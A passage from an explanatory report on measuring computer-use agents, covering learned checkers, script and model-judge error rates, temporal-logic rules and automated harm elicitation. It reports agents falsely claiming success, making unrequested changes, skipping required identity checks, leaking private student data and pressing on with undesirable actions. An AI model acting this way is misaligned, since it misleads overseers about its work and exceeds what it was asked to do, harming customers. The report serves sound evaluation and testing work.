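| 75% | 67% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 30% | 4% |
| 99% | 9% | 9% | 7% |

Common but optional screens are the main problem. A screen that appears half the time will almost certainly be missing from at least one of ten training runs. A screen that appears 99% of the time will probably be in all ten, but new runs will rarely lack it. Screens that appear at rates between these two cause the most false fails, and ten training runs aren't enough to prevent them.

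The calculation assumes that training runs and new runs happen under the same conditions, that the software always recognizes each screen, that each optional screen has a fixed place in the task, and that a run must match every essential state to pass. The figure of ten optional screens is invented. The VS Code task probably had fewer, because if it had ten, each appearing in 90% of correct runs, a model learned from three runs would have only about a 0.1% chance of accepting 11 correct runs in a row.

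Optional screens may not appear independently either. If a slow connection causes all ten to appear together, they act like a single screen, and the risk with three training runs falls from 53% to 7%. But if the retailer records all three runs on one slow afternoon, the model will require all ten, and every run on a fast connection will fail.

Errors in recognizing screens add to the risk. If the comparison recognizes each essential screen correctly 98% of the time, a correct refund run, with four essential screens, would fail 8% of the time for this reason alone. A correct run with 20 essential screens would fail 33% of the time.

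### How a wrong refund can pass

The method allows extra steps so that a harmless pop-up doesn't fail a run. This also lets harmful steps through. Suppose the agent mistakenly changes the customer's delivery address before it reads the policy:

Requests → Record → Edit address → Policy → Approved

This run passes with 100% coverage, and the customer's next order goes to the wrong address.

Agents do make mistakes of this kind. Yin and colleagues classified 3,037 failed runs on their altered websites. In 336 of them, or 11%, the agent had made every required change but had also changed something it should have left alone. For example, an agent asked to mark five invoice emails as read would fail if it also marked an unrelated one. The share may be different on ordinary websites, because the researchers chose alterations that make mistakes more likely. Such errors were 18% of failures for agents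 that read a text version of the page, but under 1% for agents that worked from screenshots alone, which rarely made all the required changes.

A wrong refund can also pass because the agent skipped required steps. As mentioned earlier, the method can lose a required step if correct runs take the steps in different orders. Suppose the retailer requires the agent to look at both the customer's record and the policy, in either order. The method learns from two correct runs:

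- Requests → Record → Policy → Approved
- Requests → Policy → Record → Approved

Merging identical screens gives this graph:

| Screen | Screens that lead to it | Dominators |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | none | Requests |
| Record | Requests, Policy | Requests, Record |
| Policy | Requests, Record | Requests, Policy |
| Approved | Record, Policy | Requests, Approved |

The graph contains the path Requests → Record → Approved, which skips the policy, and the path Requests → Policy → Approved, which skips the record, so only Requests and Approved remain essential states. An agent that went straight from the list of requests to an approval would get 100% coverage.

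More correct runs can't fix this model, because they can only add paths to the graph, and adding a path never makes a screen a dominator. If the agent uses each of the two orders half the time, three training runs have a 75% chance of including both, and ten runs have a 99.8% chance. If all the training runs use the same order, the method requires that order and rejects about half of later correct runs.

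### What would reduce these errors

A fairly simple solution to the either-order problem is for the checker to keep every screen that appears in all the correct runs, and require an order only where those runs agree. For the two runs above, it would require Requests first, Approved last, and both Record and Policy in between, in either order. *AndroidLens* (2025), a set of phone tasks, has a similar rule for steps that people have marked as unordered. It gives the whole group to an AI model, which identifies the steps the agent completed during one part of the run.

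Every dominator of the final screen appears in every correct run, so this longer list includes every step the dominator method would require. But it may also include more optional screens and so cause more false fails. Neither method can learn a requirement to do one of two things. For example, if the agent may verify the customer by phone number or by email, neither screen appears in every run, so both methods omit the requirement.

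More varied training runs reduce false fails, and the retailer can create this variety deliberately. One correct run with surveys turned off would reduce false fails more than several ordinary runs. On a replica, a tester could also speed up the network, remove notices and start from a different page. Varied runs are also more likely to visit pages in different orders, which makes it more important to solve the either-order problem.

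A person should read the learned list as well. For *WindowsWorld* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks that involve several programs, people checked that each checkpoint was necessary for the task and not just a feature of one run. *Agents as Software* (2026) similarly recommends treating rules that software derives from successful and failed runs as candidates for review. A retailer's employee could remove an optional screen such as "Survey" from the refund list.

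To catch harmful extra steps, the checker needs rules for what is forbidden. GitHub's plan to learn from failed runs could help, but a failed run also contains many harmless screens, so it is not obvious which to forbid. Suppose the checker forbids every screen that appears in a failed run but in none of the correct ones. A harmless notice that appears in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of not appearing in any of three correct runs, and a 35% chance of not appearing in any of ten. If it then appears in the failed run, the checker will forbid it. The retailer can avoid this by writing the rule by hand, for instance that the agent must not edit an address during a refund.

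The proposed time limits would not prevent either kind of false pass in the refund example, and they are hard to learn from a few runs. If the limit is the longest loading time seen in training, a new run under the same conditions has a one-in-four chance of exceeding it after three training runs and a one-in-eleven chance after ten. The retailer would do better to base the limit on how long it is willing to wait.

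### What a convincing trial would need

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the VS Code study. In the closest later work, Cho and colleagues measured how much of each new trace their learned state machines could follow, and found that this was no better than chance at separating failed runs from successful ones. Other features, such as how often the agent visited each state and how unusual its transitions were, predicted failure much better. The result shows that a run can match a learned model closely and still be wrong. It doesn't refute the dominator method, because these state machines were also learned from failed runs and so can be expected to follow them.

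Sharma and colleagues report results from training on three of their 14 correct runs and testing on the other 11, which is one of 364 possible splits. Repeating the analysis with the other splits would show how much the false-fail rate depends on the choice of training runs, without running the agent again. Trying two, five or eight training runs would show how quickly the errors decline with more training runs.

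Testing the method's general accuracy requires many tasks and many kinds of fault. A hundred runs judged by the same learned model give little evidence of how well the method would learn another task. In a useful design, Yin and colleagues ran each of 519 tasks on both an ordinary website and an altered version, with the same instruction and definition of success. The alterations included slow responses, missing buttons and forged confirmations, each of which a competent user could notice and work around. They then used software to judge every run by the data on the server, which gives a correct verdict to compare with the checker's.

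The faults must also affect different parts of the task. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied eight agents on six collections of phone and web tasks and found that 20% of the screen states accounted for about 60% of the errors. A trial that only collected failed runs would repeatedly test the checker on the same few states. Researchers would have to create some failures deliberately, such as a skipped policy, a refund of $600, or a correct refund with an unwanted change of address.

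To show with 95% confidence that the false-pass rate and the false-fail rate are both below 5%, researchers would need 59 tasks if the checker makes no mistakes. If it makes one mistake of either kind, they would need 93 tasks to show that the rate of that kind of mistake is below 5%. Each task needs its own learned model, with three training runs, and one correct and one wrong run to judge. The 59-task trial would therefore take 295 runs and cost about $156 at the price of GPT-6 Astra on low effort. The researchers would also have to confirm that the training runs were correct, and should give the same test runs to simpler checkers, including one that looks only at the final screen.

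## How often scripted checkers and model judges are wrong

A checker that rejects one correct run in ten makes a perfect refund agent appear to fail one run in ten. Error rates of this size are common. Scripts tend to reject correct runs, and many model judges also accept wrong ones.

### Correct runs that scripts reject

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five public test sets had scored as failures, to check whether each failure was real. The misjudged book list and the computer without a battery, described earlier, come from this audit. Two AI models from different companies labeled every run. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' labels, then labeled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models' labels differed about the verdict or its cause.

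Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%) the agent had completed the task, and in the other seven (4.7%) the task was broken. Another five runs left too little evidence to tell whether the verdict was right.

| Test set | What its scripts check | Failed runs audited | Correct runs rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
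| WebArena | Text of the answer, web address, page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Answer, web address, page contents, images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business application | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WebArena's scripts rejected acceptable answers because the wording didn't match. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where they ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. The audit found no errors in WorkArena's scripts, which read particular fields in the application's records. But these samples are small, so WebArena's true share of errors could be anywhere from 10% to 42%, compared with the measured 22%, and WorkArena's could be as high as 12%.

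The audit's own labels are also uncertain. On the 104 runs that all four annotators labeled, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one group of people. Without screenshots, one model found only 8 of the 14 false fails it had found with them, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A retailer that keeps only a text log of its agent's actions would have trouble noticing false fails.

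The 10.7% is a share of the runs the scripts marked as failed, not of correct runs. If it were the same for every agent, an agent with a measured success rate of 90% would have about one correct run among the ten marked as failed in every hundred, so the scripts would have rejected about 1% of its correct runs. For an agent with a measured success rate of 20%, the scripts would have rejected 30% of its correct runs.

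Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not measure false passes. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked both passes and failures on 361 OSWorld tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5. People reviewed all of the roughly 202 runs the scripts had passed and found no false passes. The scripts had failed roughly 159 runs, and two reviewers agreed that 34 of these were correct. By these counts, the scripts rejected about 14% of correct runs. They accepted none of the roughly 125 wrong runs, which puts the false-pass rate below 2.4% with 95% confidence.

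The false fails came from scripts that accepted too few answers. One task asked the agent to name a photo after the mountain it showed. The script accepted "Mount Hua" and "Huashan Mountain" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan". The reviewers found no false passes, but they judged only whether the agent had completed the task, so a refund approved without checking the policy could still count as correct.

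### Reading the application's own data

Scripts are more accurate when their authors test them on real runs. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with scripts that read each application's data directly, for example through a browser's debugging tools or a program's settings database. People judged completed runs of 120 tasks. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 (94%), and a model judge matched it on 95 (79%).

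The model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could also request more screenshots. But the errors that mattered were often tiny on the screen or didn't appear there at all. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells. The two results look nearly the same in a screenshot, but a script that reads the cells can distinguish them.

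Scripts that can read the state of the applications, as OSWorld's do, still reject some correct runs. Wei and colleagues added a repair stage. They had a strong agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared the scripts' verdicts with those of a model that had examined the same runs. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The script was wrong in 76 of these, and the system repaired 68 of the 76 within three attempts. On the tasks that people had judged, the scripts' agreement with the human verdicts rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

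The comparison still favors scripts, because the researchers kept only tasks that a script could check. They excluded 17 tasks whose results depended on appearance, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. For a refund, though, a script can read the amount and the recipient from a record. The researchers also report only overall agreement, which doesn't distinguish false passes from false fails.

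A model judge can use the application's data too. Cui and colleagues tested several judges, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, against their human reviewers' verdicts. A judge that saw only the last screenshot agreed with the reviewers about 74% of the time, and one that saw every action and the last 15 screenshots agreed about 85% of the time. The judge that Cui and colleagues designed agreed 93% of the time. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the actions, looks back at earlier screenshots if it is unsure, and finally inspects files, runs commands or operates the application itself. Based on its published scores, it accepted about 11% of wrong runs and rejected about 5% of correct ones.

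Such a judge could do damage on a production interface, since it might click Approve while checking whether the agent had already done so. Cui and colleagues recommend running the judge in an isolated environment with limited permissions. The retailer could give it an account that can view refunds but not issue them.

### How the Universal Verifier judges a run

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, a model judge that works only from the trace but examines it in far more detail. The example below uses invented criteria and points to show roughly how it would judge the refund task.

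1. *Write a rubric.* A model reads the instruction, but not the trace, and lists separate criteria with points: open the right customer's record (2 points), read the policy (3) and approve the right amount (5). In early versions, one request both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to write criteria that suited whatever the agent had done.
2. *Choose screenshots for each criterion.* A model rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion, and the system keeps the best few for each. A single view of the policy page counts even if it comes early in a run of a hundred screens.
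3. *Score each criterion twice.* The first score uses only the agent's text and actions, and the second adds the screenshots. If the agent wrote that it had read the policy but no screenshot shows the page, the two scores should differ, and the screenshots decide.
4. *Look for unrequested side effects.* A separate pass searches the run for lasting changes that nobody asked for and adds them to the rubric. In one run, an agent that had to compare shipping costs also put the product in the shopping cart.
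5. *Judge the outcome.* A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The *process score* is the number of points earned divided by the number available, leaving out criteria that don't apply to the run, such as "refer the request to a supervisor if the amount is over $100". An agent that approves a $60 refund without reading the policy earns 7 points out of 10. In the comparison with people, a run needed at least 80% to count as a process success, so this run would fail on process even if its outcome passed. If the payment company is offline, an agent that does everything right and reports the problem gets full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure because the customer has no refund.

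Learning essential states from correct runs lets an unwanted change of address through. The search for side effects is meant to catch such changes, but Rosset and colleagues' accuracy figures don't measure how well this one step works. The full checking process took 65 requests to a model for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

### Agreement beyond chance

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small computer-use model. Their own annotators labeled 140 runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labeled another 106. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

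κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the judge and the people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each passed the same number of runs but chose them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

The verifier agreed with people on 81% of the 140 runs and 88% of the 106 runs, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64 on the larger set and 0.58 on the smaller. The error rates imply that about 58% of the runs in the larger set were correct, compared with only about 17% in the smaller. When most runs fail, two judges that usually answer "fail" will often agree by chance. A judge that marked every run in the smaller set as a failure would have been right about 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

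The study also tested two older judges. WebVoyager's judge uses the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge uses the actions and a few screenshots that it rates as relevant to the task as a whole. It leaves out the final answer because agents often falsely report success. Each cell gives false passes, false fails and kappa for the outcome.

| Judge and model | 140 runs | 106 runs |
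|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 32%, 0.64 | 8%, 31%, 0.58 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 33%, 0.44 | 40%, 12%, 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 57%, 0.33 | 26%, 29%, 0.31 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45%, 24%, 0.31 | 60%, 12%, 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 44%, 0.43 | 28%, 18%, 0.36 |

WebVoyager's judge, running on GPT-4o, would pass 45% of the runs of an agent that never succeeded, on tasks like those in the larger set. A newer model made both older judges stricter, which reduced false passes but increased false fails. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes mainly from its design.

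Neither set tests that design independently. The developers used the 140 runs to improve the verifier, so it may do worse on new runs. On the 106 runs, the annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and its reasoning and could change their answers. The table uses their second answers. Measured against their first answers, the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had marked correct, and its kappa was only 0.39.

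This affects the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people about as much as people agree with each other. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.57 with each other before seeing the verifier's reasoning and 0.53 afterward. The verifier's kappa with people reached a similar level, 0.58, only after they had read its reasoning.

A stronger model doesn't always judge better. In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 128 runs of phone tasks. Agreement with their labels, measured by kappa, was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 Mini but 0.51 for the larger GPT-5.4. The larger model accepted one wrong run and rejected 27 correct ones, more than half of the runs that people had labeled correct. A tester therefore has to measure a judge's errors again after changing its model, even if the new model does better on other tests.

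### Correcting a measured success rate

Suppose the agent really succeeds in 80% of runs and the retailer uses a judge that rejects 32% of correct runs and accepts 1% of wrong ones. With s for the true success rate, f for the false-fail rate and g for the false-pass rate, the expected measured rate is

m = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g = 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 54.6%.

If the retailer knows f and g, it can solve this for the true rate:

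s = (m − g) / (1 − f − g) = (0.546 − 0.01) / 0.67 = 80%.

With ten runs the measured rate can't be exactly 54.6%, because it must be a multiple of 10%. Five passes give a corrected rate of 73%, six give 88%, and seven give an impossible 103%. This agent has about a 26% chance of getting seven or more passes. Dividing by 0.67 also magnifies random variation. The standard error of the corrected rate is about 24 percentage points, compared with 13 if a person judged all ten runs without error. The retailer would need about 35 runs with the model judge to match the precision of ten runs judged by that person.

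Comparing two versions of the agent also becomes harder. True success rates of 90% and 80% are measured as 61.3% and 54.6%. By the earlier formula for detecting a drop, detecting this difference takes about 926 runs of each version instead of 215.

The error rates are estimates too. The 32% comes from about 80 correct runs, so the true false-fail rate could be from about 23% to 43%. Even if thousands of runs gave a measured success rate of exactly 54.6%, the agent's true success rate could be between about 71% and 96%.

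A judge's error rates may also differ between agents. The Universal Verifier passed 71.0% of 593 runs by GPT-5 on WebVoyager tasks. Applying the correction with the error rates measured on Fara-7B's runs in the larger set gives an estimated success rate of 104%, so either those rates don't apply to GPT-5 or they are too imprecise to use. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, the judge with a kappa of 0.77 on runs by Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on runs by Gemini 3 Flash, although the Gemini sample had just 32 runs.

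The retailer can't solve this by measuring f and g on its own ten runs. If eight are correct and two are wrong, it would be estimating the false-pass rate from only two runs. Measuring the rates also requires a person to judge the runs, and then the retailer no longer needs the correction.

A person can still save time by reviewing only the runs that the judge rejects. In the example, 99.6% of the runs that the judge passes are correct, but so are 56% of the runs it rejects. Reviewing the rejected runs, about 45 in every hundred, would bring the measured rate to 80.2%. If the false-pass rate were 8%, the measured rate would be 81.6%, still close to the true rate. This method works less well with WebVoyager's judge and GPT-4o, because about 13% of the passes would be wrong and would go unreviewed.

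### Judging single steps

A retailer that knows a run failed will also want to know where it failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 smaller goals that the agent must complete in order. For every step of a run, annotators recorded which goal the agent was working on, whether that goal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the goal.

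Wang and colleagues then had models answer the same questions. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, with a second person who labeled the runs independently. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one.

| Question about a step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which goal is it for? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
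| Does it complete the goal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Does it make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is the goal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The judge was almost as good as a person at following the agent's actions but much worse at recognizing when a goal was impossible. It labeled goals impossible 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the annotators, and more reasoning made this worse. Such a judge could easily count an impossible task as the agent's failure.

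Even a low error rate per goal adds up over a run. The judge was right about the final status of 94.1% of the goals. If its errors were independent, it would be right about every goal in only 57% of runs with nine or ten goals. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, which would make the true figure higher.

Judging screenshots one at a time carries a different risk, because each extra screenshot is another chance for a mistake. Jang and colleagues tried a judge that looked at each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any step seemed to meet it. It wrongly accepted 188 criteria, while a judge that read the whole run wrongly accepted 79.

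A simple program may be able to detect one common failure without a model, by searching traces for repeated actions and unchanged screens. In 36 of the 122 genuine failures in the audit by Dong and colleagues, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Dong and colleagues haven't tested such a program, and they warn that a slow page could trigger a false alarm, so the program would have to allow for loading screens.

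### When people miss errors

All of these error rates assume that the human labels are right. When annotators in the Universal Verifier study saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 of their outcome judgments, about one in six, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure. Some of the changes corrected clear mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator trusted the agent's answer because it had set the right filters, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the same list.

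The verifier's explanations may also have led annotators to accept its errors. The study had no independent record of which answers were right, so it can't separate the two effects. Showing annotators some deliberately false explanations would help. If they changed their verdicts just as readily for those, their agreement with the verifier would be weak evidence that it was right.

Experts can label failed runs as successful even when no model has influenced them. AgentRewardBench is a collection of 1,302 web runs with expert labels, and Dong and colleagues drew 93 of their runs from it. No model judge had a precision above 70% against these labels, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs labelled successful in the collection and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent was asked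 to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. This was one person's view of a small sample, and the true share of successful labels that are wrong could be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

People can be much more consistent when they work slowly and have clear questions to answer. The OSWorld-Pro annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and an experienced reviewer labeled the same run independently before the two compared answers. The kappa between their first answers ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the question. Labeling runs this carefully is manageable for ten short refund runs, though it would be a lot of work for a hundred.

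The retailer can settle some questions from the payment company's records or a replica's log, without relying on anyone's opinion. On a replica, the retailer can also plant errors and test whether a checker finds them, much as Kadu and colleagues did with altered records of runs. Other questions can't be answered from any record, such as whether a reply that omits the apology is acceptable. The retailer has to decide those itself, preferably before anyone sees the agent's reply.

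## Checking runs against written rules and searching for runs that break them

The retailer can write down some of its requirements as rules, without example runs or a judge's opinion, and a program can check every trace against them. The rules also help the retailer choose which requests to test with its few runs.

### Two rules for a refund

Suppose the retailer has two rules:

- The agent must open the refund policy before it approves a refund.
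- No refund may exceed $100.

*Temporal logic* adds operators for the order of events to ordinary logic. If "approve" is true at a step where the agent approves a refund, and "policy" at a step where it opens the policy, the rules become

(¬approve) W policy

G(approve → amount ≤ 100).

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) defines six operators for traces. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any two statements. The symbol ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

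| Operator | True at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (globally) | φ holds at this step and at every later one | G(¬approve): the agent never approves a refund |
| F φ (finally) | φ holds at this step or at some later one | F reply: the agent replies to the customer at some point |
| X φ (next) | there is a next step, and φ holds there | X policy: the agent opens the policy in the next step |
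| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | (¬approve) U policy: the agent opens the policy, and approves nothing before then |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds to the end of the run | (¬approve) W policy: as above, but the agent may also finish without doing either |
| φ R ψ (release) | ψ holds up to and including the first step where φ holds, or to the end if φ never does | record R (¬approve): the agent approves nothing until after the step that opens the record |

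A trace satisfies a rule if the rule is true at the trace's first step. Suppose the agent opens the record, approves a $60 refund and then opens the policy. The second rule holds because the only refund is below $100. The first rule fails because the agent approves the refund at step 2, before opening the policy at step 3. The program can report step 2 as the violation.

The choice between U and W matters when the agent doesn't pay. If it refers a suspicious request to a supervisor without opening the policy, the run breaks the rule written with U but satisfies the one written with W. An agent that does nothing also satisfies the rule written with W, so the retailer needs another rule, such as F(approve ∨ refer), where ∨ means "or".

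Rules can also forbid extra steps that a model inferred from correct runs would accept. For example, the rule G(approve → ¬X F approve) forbids a second approval.

AgentLTL reads records of tool calls, which include each action's name and details. A computer-use trace may contain only clicks and screenshots, so software first has to work out what each click did or read it from the refund application's log. Even a perfect log can't show whether the agent took any notice of the policy after opening it.

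### Stopping a run before it breaks a rule

A program can check some rules while the agent is working. It can block an approval if the agent hasn't opened the policy, because nothing the agent does later could undo the violation. It can't enforce the rule that the agent must eventually reply (F reply) this way, since the agent might still reply at the last step.

Elkoussy and Perez tried this with seven models on artificial tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls in a set order. They scored each run by the share of rules it satisfied, weighted by importance. When the software blocked a forbidden call and warned the agent, the average score rose for five of the seven models. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, raised the average score for four models and lowered it for three. The milder version would be a poor safeguard for payments, because it let a blocked call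 through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged.

Without any blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 87.4% for following the rules but gave the right answer in only 43.3% of runs. The retailer therefore has to check the procedure and the result separately.

### Why 77.6% agreement can mean almost nothing

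In another experiment, Elkoussy and Perez used a rule to detect invented answers. They called an answer *grounded* if every name, file path and number in it appeared in something the agent had looked up. They asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 collections of Python code, which the models could search by listing folders and reading files. Each model answered ten questions per collection, with two versions of the instructions and two repetitions, which produced 1,917 usable traces in total.

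A model judge read the same traces and decided whether they supported every claim in the answer. It agreed with the rule on 77.6% of traces, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

Both figures are possible because most verdicts were "not grounded". The rule classed 20.9% of the answers as grounded, and the judge 6.4%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree on

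pₑ = 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 75.4%

of traces. The actual agreement is barely higher:

κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09.

The published percentages also determine how the verdicts overlap. For every 2,000 answers, there would be:

| | Judge: grounded | Judge: not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: grounded | 49 | 369 |
| Rule: not grounded | 79 | 1,503 |

Of the 128 answers that the judge accepted, 79 broke the rule, which contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. Some may have broken it only because the rule compares text literally and can't recognize a file path that the agent put together from two folder listings. Many of the 369 answers that satisfied the rule but that the judge rejected were probably refusals, such as "I couldn't find it", which satisfy the rule automatically because they contain no names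 to check. The comparison has no human verdicts, so it can't show whether the rule or the judge was wrong more often.

### Rules drawn from instructions and policies

Writing rules takes an expert's time, but an AI model can do part of the work. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, which uses a model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. The model is allowed to include only rules that the text states outright. For an airline's customer-service agent, it found 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. Model judges then check each trace against the rules for about two cents per trace.

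AgentPex checked 424 customer-service traces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved exactly the right result in 58 runs, but 48 of those (83%) broke at least one rule about procedure. Many of the violations were minor. The most common, with 449 instances, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. More seriously, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first doing a required identity check on seven occasions.

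People reviewed 13 violations that AgentPex reported and confirmed them all, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. They reviewed only two cases in which it had found no violation, so there is little evidence about how many it misses. Sharma, Barke and Zorn say it is not yet known whether computer-use agents break rules as often.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to find where a failed run went wrong. Its software derives some rules from tool descriptions and company policies, and adds others as it reads the run. For example, when an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, the software created a rule that recounted them from the shop's data. A model judge then uses the list of violations to find the first mistake from which the agent never recovered.

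People had marked this mistake in 170 failed runs. On the 39 retail runs, the judge found the exact step where it happened 29.9% of the time without the list of rule violations and 42.7% of the time with it. On 44 web and file tasks, the best version raised accuracy only from 32.6% to 36.4%. The list can also mislead the judge. In one run, the real problem was a connection failure, but most of the listed violations concerned the agent's choice of query. A broken rule may be a result of the failure or unrelated to it.

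Rules extracted from instructions have the same gaps as the instructions. If the retailer's instructions don't forbid a change of address during a refund, AgentPex can't extract a rule against it. A model judge that looks for side effects might still detect the change.

### Choosing requests that could break a rule

Many runs reveal little about a given rule. A $60 request hardly tests the $100 limit. An agent that skips the policy will still pay the right amount whenever the policy allows the refund. The retailer would learn more from these requests:

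- one for exactly $100 and one for $101;
- one that seems reasonable but that the policy forbids;
- one from a customer with two open orders for the same amount;
- one with a supervisor's note that changes the decision.

*Random testing* uses requests as they come, while *directed testing* picks those most likely to cause a failure. If one request in a hundred has an important note, ten random requests have a 9.6% chance of including such a request. A tester who deliberately picks one can test it in one run.

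Ahmed, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SpecOps*, automated both the choice of tests and the testing itself. They listed what five existing agents were supposed to do, such as replying to an email, backing up a folder or answering a question about sick leave. SpecOps then created one test for each feature of each agent, 99 in all. A test has four phases:

1. *Design.* One AI model writes the request, the starting data and the expected result, and a second looks for gaps. In a test where the agent had to reply to David's email with the third-quarter projections, the second model noticed that no projections existed and added them to the starting data.
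2. *Setup.* SpecOps creates the data, for example by sending David's email to a real Gmail account set up for testing.
3. *Execution.* It gives the agent the request by mouse and keyboard, and records the screen whenever it changes.
4. *Validation.* It looks for the result, here in the folder of sent mail, and compares it with what it expected. The agent had replied to David but signed the email "[your name]".

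SpecOps found 164 real bugs, raised 15 false alarms and missed 26 bugs that people noticed in the same runs, for an F1 score of 0.89. The score doesn't count bugs that didn't appear in the 99 runs, so it doesn't measure what share of all the agents' bugs SpecOps found. One run per feature will usually miss a bug that appears one time in ten.

A general-purpose agent, AutoGPT, found no bugs when Ahmed and colleagues gave it the same job. In the backup test, AutoGPT tried to copy the files itself after the agent it was testing reported an error.

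A SpecOps test cost just under $0.73 and took less than eight minutes on average. Testing the chatbot for personnel questions cost the least, at $0.20, and took under four minutes. Testing the Self-Operating Computer, which works through the screen, cost $1.58 and took over twelve minutes. A retailer should expect a test of its refund agent to cost closer to $1.58 than $0.20.

### Harm from ordinary requests

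An agent can do harm even if nobody attacks it or asks for anything harmful. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoElicit, which searches for requests that lead to such harm. Starting from an ordinary OSWorld task, an AI model suggests a plausible harm and a small change to the task's wording that makes it more likely. Other models reject wordings that are unrealistic or that ask for the harm. This produced 361 starting points from 66 tasks. AutoElicit then runs the agent on a virtual machine and checks the trace for harm. If it finds none, it revises the wording and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

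With Claude Haiku 4.5, AutoElicit reported harm for 72.5% of 109 starting points based on operating-system tasks and 60.8% of 194 based on tasks involving several applications. For about one in ten starting points, it rated the harm as high or critical in severity. In one case, an agent asked to email students about unpaid tuition attached a file listing every student's payment status.

The researchers included only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. But five harmless runs are compatible with a harm rate of up to 45%, so some of the original wordings may also have been risky. And an agent that causes harm in 12% of runs, whatever the wording, has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. Ten runs with the original wording would therefore be a fairer comparison than five.

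AutoElicit also overcounts harms. People confirmed 79.5% of the reported harms they checked. For one set of 30 severe cases with Claude Opus 4.5, it reported 28 successes, and people confirmed 17 of them.

The confirmed wordings can save runs on other agents. Jones and colleagues tried 117 of them on seven more agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the wordings caused harm at least once. A tester could therefore search with a cheap agent, then use a few runs of the expensive one to try the wordings that caused harm.

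Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, designed their tasks by hand. Their test set, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks of three kinds, with 30 of each:

- The request is harmless until the agent sees the context, as when meeting notes that it has to share contain private remarks.
- The request leaves out something important, and the agent has to ask or guess.
- The goal is contradictory or impossible.

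For each run, a model judge recorded whether the agent intended to press on regardless, and whether it actually carried out the undesirable action. Here are three of the nine models:

| Model | Intended to press on | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
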